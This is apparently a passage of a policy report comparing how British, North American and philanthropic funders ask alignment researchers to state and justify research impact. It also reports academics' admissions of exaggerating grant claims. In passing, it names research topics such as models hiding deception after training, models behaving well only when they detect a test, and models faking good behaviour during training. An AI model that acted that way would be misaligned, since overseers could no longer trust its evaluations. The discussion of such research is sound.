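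UKRI, the umbrella body for the councils, decided in December 2019 to drop both impact statements and did so from 1 March 2020. The official notice, *Pathways to Impact* (2020), says the change was meant to reduce bureaucracy and let applicants build impact into the whole proposal. It says the statements helped change research culture, but that a separate section is no longer necessary. The University of Westminster's *What we know about changes to Impact in UKRI proposals* reports a blunter explanation from UKRI, that the statements had been little help in making funding decisions. This account is second-hand, but it fits the perception among researchers, described in the University of Oxford's *What do the recent changes to Pathways to Impact mean*, that the statements weren't really part of the decision.

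After the statements were dropped, reviewers at the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council still judged a proposal's approach to impact as part of its quality. They also had to comment on the proposal's "national importance", which includes its contribution to Britain's economic success and to addressing the country's social problems. Five years later, UKRI joined the coalition behind the Alignment Project, which again required applicants to outline "pathways for impact".

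### What academics said about exaggeration

*Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact* (Chubb and Watermeyer, 2017) is the best-known study of how these statements affected applicants. Chubb and Watermeyer analysed what 50 academics in Britain and Australia, which had a similar requirement, said about writing impact statements. The interviews came from Jennifer Chubb's doctoral research. In her thesis, *Instrumentalism and epistemic responsibility* (2017), she counts 51 interviews, 30 in Britain and 21 in Australia, with mid- or late-career academics in the arts and humanities, the social sciences, the physical sciences, and the life and earth sciences.

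Several interviewees were frank about impact claims. A British professor said, "If I want to do basic science I have to tell you lies." Another would not have believed such claims but thought they would help to get the money. Interviewees called impact projections "illusions" and "made up stories". An Australian professor said that academics too ethical to bend the rules would get into trouble with their universities for failing to win grants.

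Some academics objected to being asked to predict the impact of their research. One Australian professor compared it to asking Columbus to announce in advance that he would discover the West Indies. A British professor thought that describing a smooth path from research to impact misrepresented science, since no scientist believes discovery works that way. The tension was greatest among academics in theoretical subjects and basic research.

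Other interviewees were more relaxed about the statements. An Australian lecturer saw them as telling a good story about where the research might lead, which took imagination but not lies. Interviewees also disagreed about whether the statements mattered. Some said that impact wasn't a deciding factor when they reviewed other people's applications, and others said it was. Applicants couldn't know which kind of reviewer they would get, so it was safer to assume that impact would count.

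Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council, disputed the more alarming reading of the study. Chubb and Watermeyer quote his reply that a few proposals went too far but most were accurate, and that expert reviewers were good at spotting the implausible ones. They also complain that journalists exaggerated their findings.

The interviews are good evidence that some experienced academics felt pressure to exaggerate and gave in to it, since people rarely invent discreditable stories about their own profession. But the interviews don't show how common exaggeration was. In their summary, Chubb and Watermeyer refer to "many" academics without giving a number, and 50 interviews wouldn't support a reliable estimate for two countries. Academics who resented the policy may have been keener to talk about it, or may have described ordinary salesmanship as a lie to make a point.

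The interviews also can't isolate the effect of the impact statement. Applicants compete for money with every part of a proposal, and someone who oversells the benefits to society may also oversell the science. An ideal study would compare similar applicants who did and didn't have to write a statement.

Counting later publications as independent confirmation would be a mistake. *The politics of research impact*, which reports concerns that impact policies may harm the quality of research, also draws on 51 interviews with mid- to senior-career academics in Britain and Australia, who appear to be the same people interviewed for the earlier work.

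A stronger test would compare what applicants promised with what happened. Some of the data for this exists in Britain, where universities report the impact of past research to the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of research quality. A researcher could match those reports with the original grant applications. But universities choose which successes to report, so the comparison would miss most of the promises that came to nothing. It would also need to cover many years, and a project might have had a large benefit that its application didn't predict.

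Even if reviewers know that people exaggerate, they can't easily correct for it. The UK government's Green Book tells officials to reduce their estimates of benefits to allow for optimism, which works reasonably well for deciding whether to fund a whole programme but not for choosing between applicants. If an honest applicant claims 10 units of benefit for a project worth 10, and a less honest one claims 14 for a project worth 6, a reviewer who halves every claim will score them at 5 and 7 and choose the worse project, and everyone else will learn to inflate their claims too.

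### The case for asking anyway

Researchers who spend public money owe the public an explanation of why. Most academics seem to accept this. Chubb writes that most feel a duty to share their work and want to make a difference, though many dislike having to "sell" it. The official who approves an alignment grant could have spent the money on nurses, and saying that the research problem is interesting does little to justify that choice to a taxpayer who would have preferred nurses.

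Writing the statement can also improve the research. An applicant who has to name a user may go and talk to one, and find out that the user needs something slightly different. It is much better to learn this before the project than after it. The University of Oxford thought Pathways to Impact was useful, despite its faults, because it prompted researchers to seek advice. About 15% of researchers in its mathematical, physical and life sciences division used the statements to request money for public engagement. A request for money is a more serious sign of intent than a paragraph about benefits, although some of them might have requested it anyway, and the figure shows only that they planned the activities.

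The same author admits that people often left the statement until the end. Someone who has already designed the project, costed it and booked the staff is unlikely to redesign it just before the deadline because of a conversation with a hospital manager. Fenby-Hulse's *Ending Pathways to Impact statements should signal the start of wider changes* cites a 2017 survey in which 35% of early-career researchers had never heard of Pathways to Impact and another 35% had heard of it but didn't know what it was. The requirement can't have done much to change how those researchers planned their work, though many of them would have been too junior to lead an application.

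Fenby-Hulse still worried that without the statements researchers would neglect impact and focus on whatever got them promoted. Watermeyer (2020), in *Impact agenda or impact phantom*, was more hopeful, seeing the change as a chance to replace the old incentives with a more meaningful agreement between researchers and society. Both could be right about different researchers. The requirement probably helped most those whose work had an obvious user they hadn't thought of contacting, and least those whose work had no user yet.

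### What this suggests about alignment

Nobody in these studies was applying for an alignment grant, so what follows is inference. Many alignment theorists resemble the basic scientists who found impact statements hardest to write honestly. The most important user of their work may be a company that builds a much more capable AI system in ten years. That company may not exist yet, and it can't attend a workshop or write a letter of support. An applicant can name today's developers or AISI's own researchers as substitutes, but they may not want the same things as the future company.

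The benefit is also difficult to observe, because it consists of a harm that doesn't happen. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a serious disaster, and that a successful research programme would reduce it to 5%. An evaluator who is 50% confident that the programme worked, and then sees no disaster, should become only about 51% confident, because a disaster was unlikely either way. Flood defences have a similar problem, but engineers can compare protected towns with unprotected ones across many rivers and wet winters, whereas there may be only one transition to highly capable AI.

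Byrne's defence is weaker for alignment than for most research because reviewers have no past results to draw on for AI systems that nobody has built. Expert reviewers can recognise an implausible claim about a new battery, for example, because they know how earlier batteries turned out. In alignment, they can still check the first steps of the argument, such as whether a method works on current models or whether a proof would fill a known gap.

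Alignment applicants may also be tempted to exaggerate in an unusual way, by emphasizing a modest benefit over the large one they believe in. The professor who told "lies" wanted to study a basic question and invented a practical benefit to pay for it. Many alignment researchers don't need to invent a large benefit, because they sincerely believe their work could help prevent a catastrophe. But they may worry that a reviewer will find the catastrophe far-fetched. A modest claim about regulators' needs or public trust is easier to write, even if it played no part in their decision to do the research.

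For example, a team might want to study whether training an AI system not to deceive people teaches it to hide its deception better. The invented statements below could all appear in the team's proposal.

| Statement | Who would have to act on it | When anyone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| "We will measure how often three current models hide deception after this training." | only the team | at the end of the project |
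| "AISI will be able to decide whether to rely on this training when it assesses a model." | AISI | within a year or two |
| "The findings will increase public trust in AI." | developers, journalists and the public | perhaps after several years, with surveys, though the cause would be unclear |
| "The work will reduce the risk that a future AI system escapes human control." | future developers | probably never |

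The last statement is probably the team's real reason for doing the work. The trust statement may well be false, since the team could easily find that the models are hiding more deception than anyone thought. A form that rewards only claims people can check would push the team to leave out its real reason. A form that rewards the size of the benefit would instead give the team a strong incentive to make the last statement sound more certain than it is.

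The team can avoid both problems by making the large claim conditional. It could write that if developers still use this kind of training on more capable systems, and if those systems hide deception in the same way as current ones, developers could use the results to tell when the training is unsafe to rely on. The reviewer can then judge each condition separately, and an evaluator can later check whether developers kept using the training. AISI's published form has room for a conditional claim, but it may look weak beside a competitor's confident promise. Applicants are more likely to take that risk if the funder says in advance that it won't count the conditions against them.

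## Impact requirements in the United States, Canada and the European Union

Governments in North America also ask AI safety researchers how their work will benefit society, but they differ in how they ask and how much weight they give the answer. The complexity theorist who hopes to show that debates between AI systems give stable answers would have to write a different proposal for each funder, and for one of them plan different research.

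### Evidence of safety in the American programme

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research across most of American science, offered AI safety grants before AISI did. According to NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the agency planned to spend $20 million over two years on the safety of systems that use machine learning. Its partners were Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, but NSF alone chose the winners.

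"Foundation" projects could receive up to $800,000 over up to three years, and "Synergy" projects up to $1.5 million over up to four. AISI, by comparison, suggested that projects funded through the Alignment Project last no more than two years. NSF didn't limit its programme to alignment, but its examples of unsafe behaviour included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to a definition of misalignment.

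NSF gave applicants 15 pages to describe the project. They had to include a section on broader impacts, explained below, and four sections specific to the programme:

- Components: the parts of the system that learn, and why they suit it.
- Rationale: a plain-language account of what "safe" means for the whole system, stated mathematically or in terms of measurements, and why that kind of safety is critical.
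- Safety Plan: the assumptions about the environment under which the system is safe, and techniques for establishing how safe it is.
- Validation: a plan to check those techniques through simulation, prototypes and work with actual learning systems, which could be small.

NSF returned a proposal without review if any of these sections was missing. AISI's first form, by contrast, had no field for the pathway to impact.

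A team working on a delivery robot might define safety as hitting a pedestrian on fewer than one trip in 10,000 on dry, well-lit pavement. To support that figure with 95% confidence, the team would need about 30,000 trips without a collision, so it would probably run most of them in simulation and use a real robot to check that the simulation was realistic. This claim is much narrower than "our work will make robots safer", but the team can test it before the grant ends.

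NSF also excluded projects that would increase safety mainly by improving ordinary performance. For example, a team could not count the mistakes avoided by a more accurate model as its contribution to safety.

These rules would have changed the theorist's research, because a proof alone would not have met the validation requirement. She would also have needed an experiment on a learning system, and probably a colleague to run it, but she would not have had to name a company or regulator that wanted the result. NSF said the programme would be a success if developers of future systems could explain informally why those systems were safe to deploy in unpredictable environments, and could back the explanation with rigorous evidence. Such an explanation is very close to a safety case. An ideal proposal would also argue that the work could have a lasting effect on how people design and evaluate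 such systems.

The approach suits a robot on a pavement better than a general-purpose AI model, whose environment includes anything a user might type. NSF accepted that nobody may be able to verify safety for every possible input, and allowed evidence from realistic but pessimistic conditions instead. A team studying deception would still have struggled to promise such evidence, because a model that can distinguish a test from real use might behave well in 30,000 simulations and badly afterwards.

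### Intellectual merit and broader impacts

NSF judges proposals in every field on intellectual merit (a project's potential to advance knowledge) and broader impacts (its potential to benefit society). For both, reviewers consider how original the ideas are, whether the plan is sound and includes a way to assess success, and whether the team has the skills and resources it needs. Reviewers in the safety programme also judged the four sections above.

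Both criteria are necessary, so even a brilliant proposal should fail if it has no broader impacts, as it would under AISI's rule. But broader impacts are much easier to find than a pathway to impact in AISI's sense. NSF allowed them to come from the research itself, or from activities that were directly related to it or merely complemented it. Its examples included better science teaching, public engagement, a more diverse scientific workforce, national security and economic competitiveness.

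The theorist could therefore offer to run a summer school on computational complexity for 30 students. She controls whether the school takes place, so she doesn't have to forecast what AI companies will do in ten years. That removes much of the pressure that led a British professor to talk about telling "lies". But the school would be just as valuable if her theorem had nothing to do with AI, so reviewers may learn nothing from this part of the proposal about whether the research will make AI safer. In this programme, they had to judge that from the other sections.

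NSF also accepts that an evaluation of one small activity is unlikely to be meaningful, and that assessing such activities together may be better. Individual researchers are still accountable for doing what they said they would do, and must set clear goals and plan how to document their outputs. The Green Book's railway example divides the work in much the same way.

In practice, the second criterion seems to count for less than the first. The National Science Board (2025), which sets NSF's policy, published these results from a survey of the agency's staff:

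| | Intellectual merit | Broader impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who give this criterion more weight | 61% | 5% |
| Staff who think it is clear how to assess it | 96% | 53% |

Another 34% weighed the two equally. The survey covered NSF's own staff, and the outside experts who write most of the reviews may weigh them differently. But the result is consistent with Britain's experience, where researchers suspected that Pathways to Impact statements had little effect on decisions. Officials who don't know how to assess an impact claim have good reason to rely on the part of the proposal they understand.

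Grantees reported to NSF once a year instead of once a month. Within 120 days of the end of the grant, they also had to submit a final report and a public summary of the outcomes, which NSF would post online unedited. If they missed a report, NSF would delay later instalments and any new proposals from the lead researchers. Rejected applicants received the full text of their reviews, without the reviewers' names, and an explanation of the decision, so they could tell whether the problem was the research itself or an accompanying activity such as a summer school. Teams that AISI rejected at the first stage did not get this feedback.

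### What became of the programme

NSF announced $10.9 million in awards under the programme, and ExecutiveGov put the number of projects at 11, an average of just under $1 million each. NSF had planned awards only for the 2023 and 2024 financial years, so the fact that it has since archived the programme's page doesn't show that it lost interest in AI safety.

An American alignment researcher can still apply to NSF's general calls. In August 2026 the agency opened 12 of them, worth more than $1.5 billion, in fields including computer science, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Opens $1.5B Foundational-Research Portfolio*. Researchers can request up to five years of funding where the science justifies it. They would no longer have to fill in a safety plan, but they would compete with computer scientists who have no interest in safety.

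NSF is also changing how it chooses and pays for research. Stone (2026), the official performing the director's duties, set out the plans in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*. For some goals, NSF will make more use of milestone-based funding, which depends on progress towards a technical objective the agency has defined. For others, researchers will follow their own curiosity "without regard to practical application or ancillary objectives". This second approach seems ideal for theorists, but it is hard to reconcile with a compulsory criterion about benefits to society.

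Stone also proposed "Golden Tickets", which would let a single reviewer champion a proposal that the rest of a panel might reject. This could help unusual alignment research a great deal. If each of five reviewers independently has a 20% chance of loving a proposal, there is a 6% chance that a majority will love it, but a 67% chance that at least one will. NSF would presumably have to limit the number of tickets, so the real advantage would be smaller.

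NSF is likely to keep both criteria. Federal law requires it to use them to judge grant proposals, as the University of California (2026) pointed out. The National Science Board also recommended keeping them, in a report that COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report* dates to 17 December. The board wanted clearer definitions and a new name, "Societal Benefits", for broader impacts. It also wanted researchers to consider the full range of benefits, including national security and economic competitiveness. Alignment applicants who took this advice might make a case similar to the one British ministers made for the Alignment Project.

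The rules around the criteria have been less stable. In May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, proposed new rules for grants across the federal government. Van Deelen (2026) explains in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* that political appointees would have to approve awards, and that agencies could end active grants at any time if their priorities changed. In June NSF published a draft of its own grant rules that followed much of this proposal. NSF presented the draft mainly as a clearer, better organised version of its existing guide. The University of California disagreed, objecting in particular that an undefined "NSF leadership official" would have to approve each recommendation, perhaps based on priorities that applicants had never seen.

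If an agency can cancel a grant when priorities change, long projects become much riskier. With a 10% chance of cancellation each year, a four-year project would have a 66% chance of finishing. Applicants would also have a reason to describe their impact in terms of the current government's priorities, and to keep the description vague enough to suit the next government.

NSF received more than 3,000 comments and revised the draft in October. According to FASEB (2026), a federation of American biology societies, the new version reaffirms the established review process and no longer lists a change in priorities as a reason for ending a grant. Knott (2026), in *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules*, also reported that NSF had dropped its plan to make grants easier to cancel. But FASEB warned that the change may achieve less than it seems to, because existing federal rules already let an agency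 end a grant that no longer serves its priorities if the award's terms allow it. A final OMB rule could also give agencies more power without further change by NSF.

NSF's rules were unsettled on 4 December 2026. McKenzie (2026), in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*, reported that research organisations were still objecting to limits on work with foreign partners. It is also unclear how many people will read a proposal. NSF says it typically uses at least three outside experts, but Monmouth University describes two reviews, one of which may come from NSF staff. Monmouth expects this to favour clear proposals that fit a programme over speculative ones. If so, the theorist would depend on two people understanding why her work matters.

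### Canada counts impact for more than a third

The Canadian government funds AI safety research through CIFAR, a non-profit research organisation that runs the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI). Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that the programme had a budget of C$27 million and would focus at first on current and emerging risks, not on the possibility that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's survival. AISI's Systemic grants had similar priorities. Canada also supports the Alignment Project, which has no such limit.

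CIFAR has given two main types of grant. "Catalyst" grants fund small, original projects. The first ten were worth $100,000 each for one year (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). "Solution Network" grants fund larger groups working on a particular problem. Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks* reports that the first two networks received $700,000 each, one to reduce AI systems' bias against dialects and the other to protect courts from AI-generated evidence and other synthetic content. Both problems affect people alive today, who can say whether a solution helps them.

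The second Catalyst competition was for researchers in the social sciences and humanities. CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) offered up to $70,000 a year for up to two years. The main applicant needed expertise in a field such as law, history or economics, so the theorist could not have led a project, but she could have joined one as the second lead researcher. Alignment was among the institute's priorities, and suggested topics included what it means to align AI with human values in different cultures.

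Applicants had seven pages in which to set out their objectives, methods, expected outcomes, timelines and milestones, and to describe the project's potential impact on society. CIFAR gave informing policy, reducing harm and increasing public trust as examples of impact. It published the weight of each criterion:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Potential societal impact | 35% |
| Originality and significance | 25% |
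| Research excellence of the applicants | 15% |
| Feasibility | 15% |
| Mix of disciplines in the team | 10% |

Weighting criteria creates different incentives from AISI's rule that a proposal must pass every criterion. Suppose reviewers mark each Canadian criterion from 1 to 5, and AISI requires at least 3 on each of its own. The first three proposals below illustrated AISI's rule earlier, and the fourth is new.

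| Proposal | Impact | Every other criterion | Weighted score in Canada | Result under AISI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brilliant, with no pathway to impact | 1 | 5 | 3.6 | fails |
| B: adequate in every respect | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | passes |
| C: brilliant, with an adequate pathway | 3 | 5 | 4.3 | passes |
| D: adequate, with an outstanding pathway | 5 | 3 | 3.7 | passes |

A beats B in Canada, so a strong researcher can succeed there despite a poor impact statement. But A narrowly loses to D, which explains well how society will benefit but is only adequate on everything else. In Canada, unlike under AISI's rule, each extra point for impact is worth as much as the one before, and more than a point for anything else, so applicants have a reason to exaggerate even when their impact statement is already good enough. CIFAR's reviewers may well see through inflated claims, and they may apply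 an unpublished minimum for each criterion.

The weight CIFAR gives to impact is also striking because the grants are so small. Davidson (2026), in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*, reported eight winners, two more than CIFAR had expected to fund. Even with the maximum grant of $140,000, a historian who studies how nuclear regulators learned from accidents can't do much to change how Canada governs AI. She can write something officials might use, and CIFAR lets her spend part of the grant on policy development and similar work to get it to them.

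The government seems to expect more modest results from CIFAR itself. *Grants and Contributions*, the Government of Canada's public record of its funding, lists expected results that include training and keeping skilled researchers and transferring knowledge. CIFAR can achieve both even if no project makes AI safer, while its applicants compete largely on what their work will do for society.

CIFAR asks for a report after the first year and another within 45 days of the project's end, covering the main findings and impacts. Grantees also present their work to the institute's research council and at an annual meeting. A historian whose project ends in March would have to describe its impact by mid-May, probably before any official has had time to act on the findings.

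### The European Union

The European Union's main research programme, Horizon Europe, differs from these in three ways. Applicants write a separate section on impact, which evaluators score. The call for proposals lists the expected outcomes, so applicants explain how they would contribute to those instead of choosing their own. Many grants are lump sums, which the EU pays when a team completes a work package, a block of work in its plan. No text of a 2025 or 2026 call on AI safety or trustworthy AI was found for this comparison, so the EU's row in the table below is empty.

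Outcomes set by the funder should help theorists in the same way ARIA's programme theses do. Lump sums would raise the same difficulty as milestones, because the theorist would need work packages she could complete even if her theorem turned out to be false.

### Common and local requirements

| Programme | Total money | Size and length of a grant | What applicants say about impact | How reviewers judge it | Reporting |
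|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Alignment Project | £27 million by February 2026 | £50,000 to £1 million; six to 24 months suggested | a pathway to impact, with no field of its own on the first form | one of five criteria, all of which a proposal must pass | typically monthly calls, then a final report |
| US: Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million planned | up to $1.5 million; up to three or four years | a section on broader impacts, plus a plan to demonstrate safety | one of two general criteria, both necessary, plus four for this programme | yearly, then a final report and a public summary |
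| Canada: second Catalyst competition | over C$1 million awarded | up to C$140,000; up to two years | potential impact on society, within a seven-page description | 35% of the total | after one year and at the end |
| EU: Horizon Europe | | | | | |

Three programmes are too few to show what is typical of governments, but AISI is not unusual in asking for an impact claim. All three funders want a benefit beyond the research itself and make it part of the competition. They also judge whether the team can carry out its plan, and they collect the final account of the results from the researchers at or soon after the end of the project. In alignment research, this is usually years before anyone can know whether the impact claim was right.

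Other requirements differ by funder. Only AISI asks for a connection to the needs of industry or regulators, and only NSF required a plan to demonstrate safety. AISI's monthly reports are far more frequent than those of the other two. The Challenge Fund required applicants to argue that the research would not happen without the grant, but neither of the North American calls did. NSF also barred applicants from promising to contribute their own money, which rules out one of the few pieces of evidence about additionality that a funder can check.

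NSF accepted proposals only from American organisations, and CIFAR requires lead researchers to work at Canadian universities, whereas the Alignment Project has funded teams in eight countries. American and Canadian officials can therefore count trained students and employed scientists as a domestic benefit, even if the research fails. Britain gets much less of that benefit when AISI funds mathematicians abroad, so the case for those grants depends more on whether their research proves useful.

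## What philanthropic funders ask for instead

Philanthropic funders of alignment research are much freer than government funders to decide what applicants must explain, because they don't have to show that the work benefits one country's taxpayers or account to a parliament for the money. They mostly ask about impact in fewer words than AISI does, and they are more open about fearing a catastrophe. Some of them barely check the results afterwards. There are exceptions, and some application forms are long even when the question about impact is short.

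### Three hundred words for Open Philanthropy

Coefficient Giving, the largest of these funders, held an open competition for technical research in early 2025, when it was called Open Philanthropy. According to its *Request for Proposals* (2025), it expected to spend about $40 million over five months, typically in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest, a quarter of what AISI allowed in the three main fields of its form. Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks.

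The foundation then invited the promising applicants to describe their research plans, organisation, timeline and budget, and suggested a six-week deadline. This and a short video call would probably be enough for a small grant. The foundation hoped to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), the original version of the call, had counted the two months from the application, so the work probably took longer than expected.

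Open Philanthropy didn't require a pathway to impact. It described two reasons for funding the research and warned applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to these:

- AI agents about as capable as human experts may soon do much of the world's office work, and might develop goals that nobody gave them.
- Many of the techniques that could keep such agents safe would probably fail on systems far more capable than people, so researchers need a more principled theory of how AI systems behave.

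The foundation had in effect written most of the impact claim itself, much as ARIA's programme directors do. A team that wanted to test whether models fake good behaviour during training had to propose a good experiment, but didn't have to explain why the question mattered.

Our complexity theorist, who wants to prove when debate between AI systems gives stable answers, would have had more trouble, even without a pathway requirement. Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas, marked eight as favourites and set a high bar for three others, including new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. It mentioned debate under one of the favourites, but wanted experiments that stress-test it. The only area labelled as theoretical was about why models generalise from their training as they do. She could still have applied, since the foundation expected to fund some work outside its list, but listed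 areas had priority.

Open Philanthropy said its list of research areas reflected what its evaluators were familiar with and was not an objective ranking. In a footnote to the original call, it accepted that fundamental research often takes years or decades to produce usable techniques, but argued that there might be enough time anyway. AISI's reviewers may have thought the same, but theorists reading AISI's criteria had no such assurance.

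Open Philanthropy invited some applicants whose first attempt fell short to revise and resubmit it, whereas AISI gave no individual feedback to the people it rejected at that stage. The call contains no reporting terms or payment schedule, although individual grant agreements may well have included them. Open Philanthropy limited overheads to 10% of direct costs, so a project with $500,000 in direct costs could add at most $50,000 for the university's buildings and administration. Universities often want more, and the foundation offered to treat some grants as gifts where this would persuade a university to waive the charge.

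Open Philanthropy asked much more about impact when funding work on AI policy. Its AI governance call listed theory of change first among the criteria, followed by the applicants' track record and strategic judgement, and the project's risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. This difference makes sense because a reviewer can judge a proof partly as mathematics, while a policy paper achieves almost nothing if no official reads it.

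### Humanity's prospects in three sentences

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants mainly for one donor, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. SFF asks about impact on a larger scale than any other funder, but allows one of the shortest answers. The *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, since replaced, gave charities one to three sentences to explain their plan for improving "humanity's long term prospects for survival and flourishing". The *SFF org funding application for 2021-H2* used the same wording. SFF still considered plans for impact in 2026, when a university could submit several applications only if each had its own plan.

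Our theorist's university might have written this (invented) answer:

> Over the next two years we will find out whether debate gives reliable answers when the debaters are slightly wrong. If it does, developers will have one more way to oversee AI systems whose work people can't check. The grant would pay for two mathematicians.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) warned that the rest of its form might take several sittings. It asked for an organisation chart, an anonymised list of salaries, a one-page budget and a separate attachment about the organisation's history. A charity also had to estimate how confident it was that it would spend the money as planned, and the model answer included "I'm 60% sure". AISI's first form had no field for uncertainty. But SFF's question was about spending, so a charity could say it was 80% sure of hiring a mathematician without estimating how likely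 the mathematician's work was to make AI safer.

Most of the remaining questions were about additionality, though SFF didn't use the word. Applicants had to say:

- how much money they already had that could pay for the plan
- which other funders they were approaching, and how likely each was to say yes
- who had turned them down, and why they thought it had happened
- how their plans would change if they received about half the amount.

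The form also invited them to name past supporters who had declined to fund this work.

These questions are better than asking an applicant to declare that the research "would not otherwise occur". Suppose a charity reports a 50% chance of money from one foundation and a 20% chance from another, either of which would cover the project. If the two decisions are independent, the project has a 60% chance of going ahead without SFF, so an SFF grant adds on average 40% of the project's value. The charity could lie about the percentages, but SFF reserved the right to share applications with other funders, who would know whether they had heard from the charity. A rejection elsewhere makes the grant more necessary but also suggests that another funder found the project weak.

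The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 round. Applicants to the main round had until 22 April to apply, could expect results in September, and would receive any money by the end of the year. They normally first had to win a "Speculation Grant" from someone on a list of trusted individuals, and most who won one received the money within a month. A panel of "Recommenders" then judged the remaining applications, though SFF required them only to skim each one.

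The Survival and Flourishing Fund sets no reporting requirements for the grants it recommends and generally doesn't follow what grantees do afterwards, though the body that pays out the money may require reports. For approved grants to charities, payment typically takes about 20 working days, plus one to three months if a donor's fund needs to make further checks. Grantees receive money to spend, rather than repayment of salaries they have already paid. The small charity from the earlier example, which needed £100,000 in reserve because AISI pays monthly in arrears, would here need enough to last until the transfer arrived.

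SFF does attach one condition with some public purpose, which is that grantees must by default release their intellectual property as open source. AISI's Systemic grants required only software to be open.

Little discourages SFF applicants from exaggerating. They make an enormous claim in three sentences, and SFF may never compare it with the results, whereas a government grantee explains a fairly modest claim at length and then talks to an official every month. A careless claim could still hurt a charity's next application if Recommenders remember it, but SFF chooses new Recommenders for each round.

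The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks for more when impact is easier to measure. In 2026 it ran a separate round on climate change. The *SFF Supplemental Climate Change Application* has an optional question about the "causal pathway" from the organisation's work to a lower global temperature. Anyone can look up the global temperature, but there is no such figure for humanity's prospects for survival. Perhaps SFF asks so little about how an organisation's work would improve those prospects because it doesn't expect anyone to describe this reliably.

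### Other private funders

The Long-Term Future Fund supports individuals as well as organisations, and it expects most of the projects it funds to be about reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples humanity. Applicants can promise very small outputs. In the application form for an older round, the fund suggested that someone might spend a few months on an open alignment problem and produce "a few blog posts or videos". A newcomer can honestly promise that, because writing about a problem doesn't require solving it.

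For its round in early 2025, the Long-Term Future Fund set a deadline of 15 February and promised decisions by 31 March and money in April. A former member of the fund had earlier written, in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, that it had not done a good job of staying fast and reliable as applications multiplied. A late decision can hurt researchers without savings as badly as a late reimbursement.

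The application form for the Astralis Foundation's 2026 call on "middle powers" took under an hour to complete, which shows how little time a private funder can ask of applicants. Most grants would be between $100,000 and $2 million, and the foundation expected to reply within four weeks and decide within eight. The call was about policy, so it didn't compete directly with the Alignment Project.

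| Funder and round | What the money is for | Expected time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 technical call | preventing harm from misaligned AI, now and beyond human level | two weeks for the first form; about two months after the full proposal |
| Long-Term Future Fund, early 2025 | reducing existential risk, mostly from AI | about six weeks after the deadline |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 main round | humanity's survival and flourishing | about five months after the deadline |
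| Astralis Foundation, 2026 | helping middle powers make AI safer | a reply within four weeks; a decision within eight |

Some private funders are stricter. Schmidt Sciences ties later payments to progress, which is close to a government milestone. Longview, a philanthropic adviser that runs a pooled fund for reducing catastrophic risks, tests whether a project has a "legible theory of change". Longview tells donors that they can give without investigating each organisation themselves, so it presumably has to explain its choices to them, much as officials have to explain theirs to Parliament.

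That suggests the differences depend more on whose money a funder spends than on whether it is public or private. A funder who spends other people's money needs reasons those people can follow, and will ask applicants to supply them. SFF works mainly for one rich man who already agrees with its aims, so it has less need of them. This doesn't explain every case, since Schmidt Sciences also spends a private fortune.

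### General support

AISI's programmes fund projects, while some philanthropic funders also offer general support, which pays for an organisation and lets it change its plan without asking the funder. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy offered general support to existing research organisations outside universities, as well as grants for single projects of six months to two years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asked for a budget covering the whole organisation over at least a year.

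A charity applying for general support can admit that each of its projects will probably fail and still make a strong case. Suppose it has five researchers, each trying a different approach to alignment with a 10% chance of working. With project grants, it needs five proposals, each for an approach with a 10% chance. With general support, it can write one proposal and claim a 41% chance that at least one approach will work, if the chances are independent. If all five approaches share an obstacle that has a 50% chance of defeating them together, and each has a 20% chance otherwise, the figure falls to 34%, which is still more than three times the chance for any single approach.

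AISI also funds a portfolio, and it could make the same argument to the Treasury about its 60 projects. But it requires each grantee to defend a single approach, so grantees get no credit for the portfolio.

Flexibility also helps. If one of the five approaches fails in month three, the charity can move the researcher working on it to another the next day, which the government's model agreement wouldn't allow. The Howard Hughes study gives some reason to think this freedom produces more ambitious work.

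General support gives a funder much less to check. The funder has to trust whoever runs the organisation, because it is relying on their judgement rather than on a plan. General support also requires an organisation to fund, so it can't help an economist who wants to try alignment research for six months.

### From AISI to Resolution

In 2026, some of the people who had asked researchers for impact claims on the government's behalf needed funding for their own research. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, announced that he was leaving to start a non-profit. In *Reflections on AISI*, he gives family reasons and a move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, and doesn't mention the terms of government grants. He calls AISI his favourite job so far and thinks that friction with the rest of government had decreased in many ways.

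The new organisation, Resolution, launched under the name Sequent. Its founders come from AISI's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project, and from Timaeus, a group whose alignment research uses a mathematical theory of how neural networks learn. They include Jacob Pfau, one of the main contributors to the safety case sketch for debate. The founders wanted to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

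Coefficient Giving granted Resolution up to $160 million. The base is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. Resolution says six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation of the grant. An ordinary applicant to the foundation's 2025 technical call who used all the suggested time could have waited about four months for $50,000. The base alone is about three times the size of the government's £27 million Alignment Project fund, which supported 60 projects and was worth about $36 million at the exchange rate the project used for its launch.

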